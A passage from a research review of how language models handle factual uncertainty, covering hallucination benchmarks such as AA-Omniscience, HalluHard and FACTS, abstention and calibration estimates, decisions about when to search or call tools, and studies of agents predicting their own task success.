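Removing easy questions can't explain the drop. A question that Argon answers correctly isn't counted in the numerator or denominator of the hallucination rate, so deleting it doesn't change the rate. The drop must come from the corrected questions, the new questions or the grading.

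Faulty questions are a likely cause because they hurt a cautious model most. Out of 1,000 questions on version 1, Argon got about 510 right and 74 wrong. At a rate of 4%, it would have made about 20 errors. If one question in twenty had a wrong reference answer, a model that knew the true answers would still be marked wrong on 50. Those 50 would be two thirds of Argon's errors but only about an eighth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 377. A more lenient grader could have a similar effect by marking near misses as partly correct instead of wrong. Artificial Analysis lists the changes but doesn't separate their effects, so this explanation remains a guess. Either way, a rate as low as 15% on version 1 probably reflected flaws in the test as well as in the model.

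The new set seems fairly resistant to memorisation. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and finds an average difference of only 0.2 points. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have scored higher on them.

### What Gemini 4 changed

Two weeks after Argon, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, at first only for people working in cyber defence. Carbon leads version 1.1 with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. (Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.)

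Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score put its accuracy at 58% to 59%. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, which implies that it gets 22% wrong. Opus 5.5 has an accuracy of 66% at its second-highest effort setting, and the table assumes the same accuracy at the highest. Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it is at most 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy can be at most about 48%, which is the figure used in the table.

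| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Selective accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% | 18% | 16% | 79% | about 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | about 70% |

Yona and colleagues found no model that answered a large share of SimpleQA Verified correctly while rarely being wrong. The Gemini 4 models largely do this on AA-Omniscience. None of the eight earlier models in the version 1 table had a selective accuracy above 77%. Argon reached 87% on that version while getting half the questions right, so the improvement doesn't depend on the new questions. No model yet answers nearly everything correctly, and even Fable 5.1 gets only about two thirds right.

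Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Per 100 questions, Fable gives 10 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon scores higher at a penalty of 1 point, but Fable would score higher if the penalty were below about 0.6, as it may well be for someone who checks every answer anyway.

#### Stricter or better at choosing

If Carbon had to answer every question, it would get at least 58% right. It might also correctly answer some of the 37% it declined, and how well it chose which questions to decline depends on how many. The table shows results for three possible values of forced accuracy, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

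| Forced accuracy | Carbon: right answers lost | Errors avoided | Implied AUROC | Argon: right answers lost | Errors avoided | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 88% | 0.99 | 20% | 95% | 0.96 |
| 70% | 17% | 85% | 0.92 | 31% | 93% | 0.92 |
| 80% | 27% | 77% | 0.83 | 40% | 90% | 0.86 |

A forced accuracy of 70% or less seems more plausible for Carbon than 80%. No model has answered more than 68% of the questions on this version correctly, and Fable, which reached 68%, answered about nine in ten. It would be surprising if Carbon could answer far more of them correctly than Fable. A forced accuracy of 70% or less implies an AUROC of at least 0.92, above the range of 0.70 to 0.85 where most of the values surveyed by Yona and colleagues fell. Carbon would then be losing fewer correct answers than their simulation predicts for models in that range. If its forced accuracy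 were 80%, Carbon would be withholding many correct answers, and its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones would be ordinary.

So the Gemini 4 results are probably evidence of better discrimination, though the improvement may be modest. A model with a forced accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the older range, would have a selective accuracy of about 88% if it answered only 63% of the questions, as Carbon does. By this estimate, answering fewer questions would by itself raise accuracy from 70% to 88%, and better discrimination would add only the last five points to reach Carbon's 93%.

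The same reasoning applies to the Claude models. Fable answers so many questions that its results don't determine its AUROC, which could be 0.71 if its forced accuracy is 72%, or 0.88 if its forced accuracy is 69%. If Fable answered only when it was more confident, it might match Carbon or fall well short of it.

Even the difference between the two Gemini models has more than one possible explanation. Carbon answered about 12 or 13 more questions per 100 than Argon, and about four fifths of the extra answers were right. If both models would get 70% right when forced to answer every question, their implied AUROCs are the same, and Google could have produced the difference just by lowering the confidence threshold for answering. If Carbon also knows more than Argon, the improvement has to be explained differently.

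These estimates depend on the bell-curve assumption and on the forced accuracy, which is unknown. Part of a high AUROC may also come from recognising which of the 42 topics are difficult.

Artificial Analysis could remove most of the doubt by also asking for a best guess after every abstention, as Zong and colleagues did. It could then measure each model's accuracy when it must answer every question, and count the right answers the model had withheld. Varying the stated penalty would show the whole trade-off curve.

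#### Google's account

Google says its models hallucinate less, but the reported claims don't identify the cause. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reviews the model card and safety report and lists fewer hallucinations among the main findings. The model card still names hallucination as a general limitation of such models. Thezvi also criticises Google for comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

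Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that, according to Google, Carbon cut unsupported claims by twice as much as Argon had. Google also says that when Carbon can't complete an action, it declines instead of making up a result. That describes a more cautious model, and caution about actions may well go together with caution about facts. But we can't tell from this whether Carbon is better at estimating its chance of being right.

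Google had a clear incentive to make its models cautious. Developers often quote Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. One of them, AA-Omniscience, accounts for 15 of the index's 100 points, ten for accuracy and five for a low hallucination rate. By the shares above, Carbon gets 5.8 points for accuracy and 4.5 for its low hallucination rate, while Opus 5.5 gets 6.6 and about 2.4. Carbon led Opus 5.5 on the index by one point, 59 to 58, according to Tom's Hardware. With Opus 5.5's hallucination rate, Carbon would have scored about two points lower and lost first place.

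This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for in 2025. The rates of OpenAI's and Google's models fell in the year after the test appeared, which suggests that the scoring may have contributed but doesn't prove it. Anthropic's rates rose under the same scoring.

The incentive is also a reason to be suspicious of Argon's low rate. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report in which two sources said the model might suffer from "benchmaxxing", meaning engineers had tuned it for test scores at the expense of practical use. A model tuned to decline short expert questions might be less careful when writing a biography. Argon also wrote about 62,000 tokens per task across the Intelligence Index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. If it uses some of those tokens to recheck what it recalls, part of its low rate may come from extra computation that users of a cheaper setting wouldn't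 get.

### Developers' own figures

Developers' figures for the same models are often far lower. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on its own measure, while Artificial Analysis found 51% on AA-Omniscience. Part of the gap arises because the 51% is a share of only the questions Astra failed to answer correctly. Its errors were 19% of all questions and 23% of the answers it gave. Both figures are still several times OpenAI's, presumably because the AA-Omniscience questions were deliberately chosen to cover facts that models find hard.

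The choice of test material can also make progress look larger or smaller. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. According to bb.lv, individual claims were correct 23% more often than with GPT-5.4, but factual errors in whole replies fell by only 3%. OpenAI cautioned that these were selected, difficult cases and did not represent ordinary traffic. Such a test is closer to everyday use than a list of expert questions, but a model can avoid errors without estimating its confidence, by being vague or leaving out doubtful claims.

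Very few published figures directly measure the confidence of the leading models. Artificial Analysis could provide some, because it runs HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the official prompt instructs models to give a confidence with every answer. The company publishes only accuracy for this test, but it could add calibration error and AUROC without running more questions. Half of the set tests reasoning, so only the other 500 questions would help measure how well models' confidence matches their recall.

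## Search, wider knowledge and the question of decline

There are several reasons to expect interest in self-calibration to fade. AA-Omniscience tests models without a search engine, but many assistants have one and needn't rely on memory. Larger models know more, so they have fewer gaps to recognise, and search can fill many of the gaps that remain. A separate checker can compare a claim with a source without using the model's confidence. Abstaining loses correct answers, about half of them in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, whereas a search may turn a doubtful answer into a right one. Chen and colleagues, who work in the field themselves, also criticised it in 2026, arguing that the standard measures of confidence mostly detect consistency.

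The strongest evidence for search comes from short factual questions. Without search, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini each answered less than a quarter of SimpleQA questions correctly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. About 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, which leaves little room for higher scores.

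### Real references, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three replies. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

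An automated grader extracts individual claims, finds the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support what the model attributes to it. For programming, it checks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and grades each reply as a whole.

Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60.0% of cases without search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. These rates are averages over the four subjects. With search, Opus hallucinated far less on research papers and medical guidelines, but its rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

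The rates don't show how many claims were false, because a true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination. Requiring citations also puts a model without search at a severe disadvantage, since it must recall both the fact and where it was published.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report wrong references separately. Subtracting these from the total leaves the claims that cite a genuine source which doesn't support them:

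| | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Genuine reference, unsupported content | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| All hallucinated claims | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |

Search removed about four fifths of the wrong references in both models. It also halved the number of Opus's claims that cited a genuine reference that did not support them, but barely changed that number for GPT-5.2-thinking. GPT-5.2-thinking still improved somewhat, because many more of its references were genuine, and the share of those that did not support the claim fell from 66% to 49%.

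Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a search can find each kind of information. A paper's title appears on many web pages, so a single search can confirm that the paper exists. Its detailed findings often appear only in the full text, usually a PDF, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the search results. Claude also cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers, which probably explains why GPT misreported its sources more often.

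Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation, apparently because the model treated its own earlier text as reliable.

#### Checking claims from outside

The HalluHard grader is an example of external checking. On about 120 claims, it matched the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators needed about ten hours. The grader's searches cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of running a small GPT-5 model.

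A check like this can catch even an error the model repeats every time. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still finds confidence useful for deciding what to check first. This matters more for a long report with hundreds of claims than for a single date.

Fan and colleagues also conclude that models need to be more aware of their uncertainty. In a separate test without long answers or citations, models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. The training data may contain just enough about an obscure title for the model to attempt an answer, but it contains nothing about an invented one. A model that searches only when a title is completely unfamiliar would therefore not search for the obscure ones.

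### Closed-book and search scores

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with and without search, using different questions for each test. The closed-book set, used without search, has 2,104 questions of interest to users. Their answers are in Wikipedia, but five open models all failed to answer them. The search set has 1,884 questions, many of which require several facts, such as the sum of three boxers' birth years. Every model used the same search engine.

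In the table, "declined" means that the model didn't attempt an answer, and "wrong" is the remainder.

| | Closed-book: right | Wrong | Declined | Search: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
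| o4-mini | 20.4% | 69.1% | 10.5% | 66.2% | 26.6% | 7.2% |

The closed-book and search questions differ, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure what search adds. But accuracy across all 15 models ranged from 16% to 76% on the closed-book questions and only from 60% to 84% on the search questions. A model that remembers little can apparently make up much of the difference by searching.

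Abstention still matters when a model can search. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini answered about the same share of the search questions correctly, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it declined less often when it had failed to find the answer.

Progress on these two tests has been modest since then. In March 2026, the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both, with 85.6% on the search questions and 78.9% on the closed-book ones. Each score is about two points above Gemini 3 Pro's, a gain close to the margin of error.

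### Deciding when to search

Yona and colleagues reply that search makes self-knowledge more important. In their terms, tools solve a storage problem, because the model no longer has to hold every fact, but create a control problem. The model must decide when to search, when to stop and what to believe if a source contradicts its memory. They add that a low error rate on a test with search may reflect a good search engine and be weak evidence that the model is aware of its limits, and that a lack of such awareness becomes a problem when the search fails.

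A simple calculation shows when this awareness is worth having. Let p be the chance that the model's remembered answer is right, r the chance that it will be right after a search, and c the cost of searching as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Searching is better when

r − c > p

With r = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the model should search whenever p is below 0.8. It will search too little if it overestimates p and too much if it underestimates it. But if c is close to zero and searching never makes an answer worse, the best policy is to search every time, and an estimate of p is hardly useful. Yona and colleagues' argument therefore depends on c being large enough to matter or on searches sometimes making answers worse.

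The choice of what to believe is a separate matter. *KbSD* (2026), a method for training search agents, sorts questions into four cases:

| | Search finds enough support | Search doesn't find enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory is reliable | Combine the two | Trust memory |
| The model's memory is unreliable | Trust the search results | Abstain |

During training, the researchers measure how reliable the model's memory is by sampling several answers without search and grading them. In use there are no grades, so the model has to recognise whether its memory is reliable.

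A model's confidence can mislead it when a source contradicts what it believes. Yona and colleagues want to penalise agents that accept a source which conflicts with something they know. A model that firmly believes Barack Obama was born in Chicago would then have a reason to reject a correct source. For such errors, the source's reputation is a better guide than the model's confidence, and the model needs no self-knowledge to judge it.

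### Searching without need

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that searching has drawbacks. They tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. The other half are answerable questions of similar length and subject. The models could make up to ten searches of Wikipedia.

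With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of this fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, so the harm was usually slight.

Xie and colleagues measured the computation used per correct reply, counting an appropriate abstention as correct, and found that search doubled it on average. When they raised the number of searches allowed to o4-mini from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and stopped improving after about seven, while correct abstentions kept falling. Models abstained more often when the search results contained evidence against answering, but searches don't always return such evidence. For example, a search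 for the winner of a future World Cup will mostly return pages about past ones.

Models also use tools other than search when they don't need them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when none of the available tools was relevant to a request, leading models still called one 19.8% of the time and open models 37.5%. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 simple tasks. Prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls, but they also did so on hard tasks that needed the tools, where accuracy fell most.

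Whether a tool call is needed depends on the model, since a large model may remember what a small one has to look up. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) criticises earlier tests for labelling each question as needing a tool or not, regardless of the model. It also finds that models don't always act on what they register about their own need for a tool. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) similarly describes agents that keep querying a source after judging that it repeatedly fails them.

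As with GPT-4o in the abstention experiment of Kumaran and colleagues, better estimates of confidence wouldn't be enough to fix this.

Several groups are therefore training models to decide when to search. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) points out that rewarding only the final answer teaches this poorly, because a model may guess correctly without searching, or search usefully and then make a mistake in reasoning. Its method also rewards individual search decisions, using the model's uncertainty at each step to estimate whether the model could have continued without searching. *MetaRAG* (2026) estimates at each step whether the model believes it can already answer, then compares this belief with what the model does, so it can detect both needless searches and answers given too soon.

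### Predicting success on a task

An agent also has to judge whether it can complete a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this ability in three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were somewhat better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude models were an exception. The more capable ones were less overconfident and apparently had a higher AUROC, although most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

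In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them, so a model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. After each accepted job, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

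Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half the time. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not. It had learned to apply a stricter threshold without getting better at predicting which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the losses came mainly from overconfidence. Moon's small open models, by contrast, made little use of the probabilities they were given. One possible reason for the difference is that Barkan and colleagues allowed each model its own degree of risk aversion, which is a looser standard than following a stated threshold.

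In the third experiment, ten models worked on 500 software repairs and re-estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Only four of the ten predicted the outcome significantly better at the end than at the start, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

Models were still overconfident in later tests. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, asked after finishing its tasks, estimated a success rate of 77% when the true rate was 22%. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) tested newer models on command-line tasks. On the easier of two sets, the average estimate was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The models gave lower estimates on the harder set, but their success rates fell by more.

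High AUROC values from agents can be misleading. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.79 for an untrained Qwen2.5-7B when its estimates from every step are pooled. But failed attempts tend to last longer, so a rule that assigns less confidence to later steps can do as well without any information about the agent. Before its first action, with random sampling turned off, the same agent gave an estimate of exactly 0.50 for every task in a sample of 64, so those estimates could not help it decide which tasks to attempt.

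These results seem to conflict with the evidence of needless searching. An agent that overestimates its abilities and acts on that estimate should search too little. The agents and tasks differ between studies, but the most likely explanation is that habits from training often trigger the searches, which depend little on the agent's confidence.

### Uncertainty in a conversation

Some researchers want to change what the field studies. It usually divides uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it wouldn't. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that this division breaks down when a model can talk to its user.

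If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. More knowledge about films wouldn't settle it, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, yet the model can reduce it by asking which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues also show that the definitions conflict in simpler cases. If a model has narrowed the possibilities to "certainly yes" and "certainly no", its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under a definition based on disagreement, but close to its minimum under one based on how many possibilities remain.

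They propose three lines of research. The first concerns what the user has left out, either about the facts or about the task. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous. They also cite a comparison in which the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The second is about which follow-up questions to ask, and when to stop before the user loses patience. The third would replace a single number with an explanation of which answers are possible, why the model can't choose between them and what would settle the matter.

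Kirchhof and colleagues concede that a number is still better when software has to apply a threshold. For standard exchanges such as filling in a form, they also accept the objection that a model could learn to ask good questions just by imitating recorded conversations, but they warn that such a model might ask for something the user has already told it.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case. It observes that most research on uncertainty still uses single questions, while agents already work on complex tasks, and calls for methods that track uncertainty as it changes during an interaction. Both papers treat measuring uncertainty as essential and object mainly to the settings in which researchers have measured it.

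### Fewer papers, new methods or lower hopes

"Decline" could mean that researchers publish less, have changed their methods, or expect less. The evidence is weakest for the claim that they publish less.

Counts of papers by year are scarce and only indirectly relevant. Kirchhof and colleagues counted preprints in computer science, statistics and mathematics with "aleatoric" or "epistemic" in the title or abstract, and found a record of about one a day in 2024. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) counted 5 papers on its subject in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 13 in the first half of 2025, a slightly faster pace than in 2024. The first count includes much work unrelated to language models, the second covers only programming errors, and neither extends to 2026.

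The papers of late 2026 are better evidence. At least nine papers from October and November deal at least partly with models' confidence, abstention or decisions to search, including the studies by Moon and by Terven and colleagues, and the work on agents that predict their own failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which offers a taxonomy and a protocol for testing such methods, appeared a month earlier. The main machine-learning conferences also still accept work on the subject, including the critical paper by Chen and colleagues at ICML 2026. Self-calibration could still be a shrinking share of AI research, because the field as a whole has grown quickly.

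The large companies are also still working on the subject. OpenAI argued in 2025 that tests should stop rewarding guesses, two of the three researchers who proposed faithful uncertainty work at Google, and Xie and colleagues studied needless searching at Apple. The companies' practice is less consistent. For example, the main score on Google's FACTS benchmark is plain accuracy, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

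Methods have clearly changed. Much of the best-known work from 2022 to 2024 looked for better ways to read a finished model's confidence, as with P(True) and semantic entropy. Many later papers train the model to state its confidence, abstain or search, and several, including *CalibraRL*, use reinforcement learning. The shift isn't complete, and training isn't new, since Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) in 2022. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* argues for returning to a separate confidence score, which lets a developer change the threshold without retraining the model.

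Expectations have fallen too, at least among some of the field's leading critics. Chen and colleagues want researchers to stop refining measures that use no graded answers and rely instead on training with known answers and checking individual facts. Yona and colleagues would settle for models that express their doubts faithfully. Terven and colleagues' trained checker clearly improved the choice of answers on trivia, but they still consider reliable abstention across different sets of questions unsolved.
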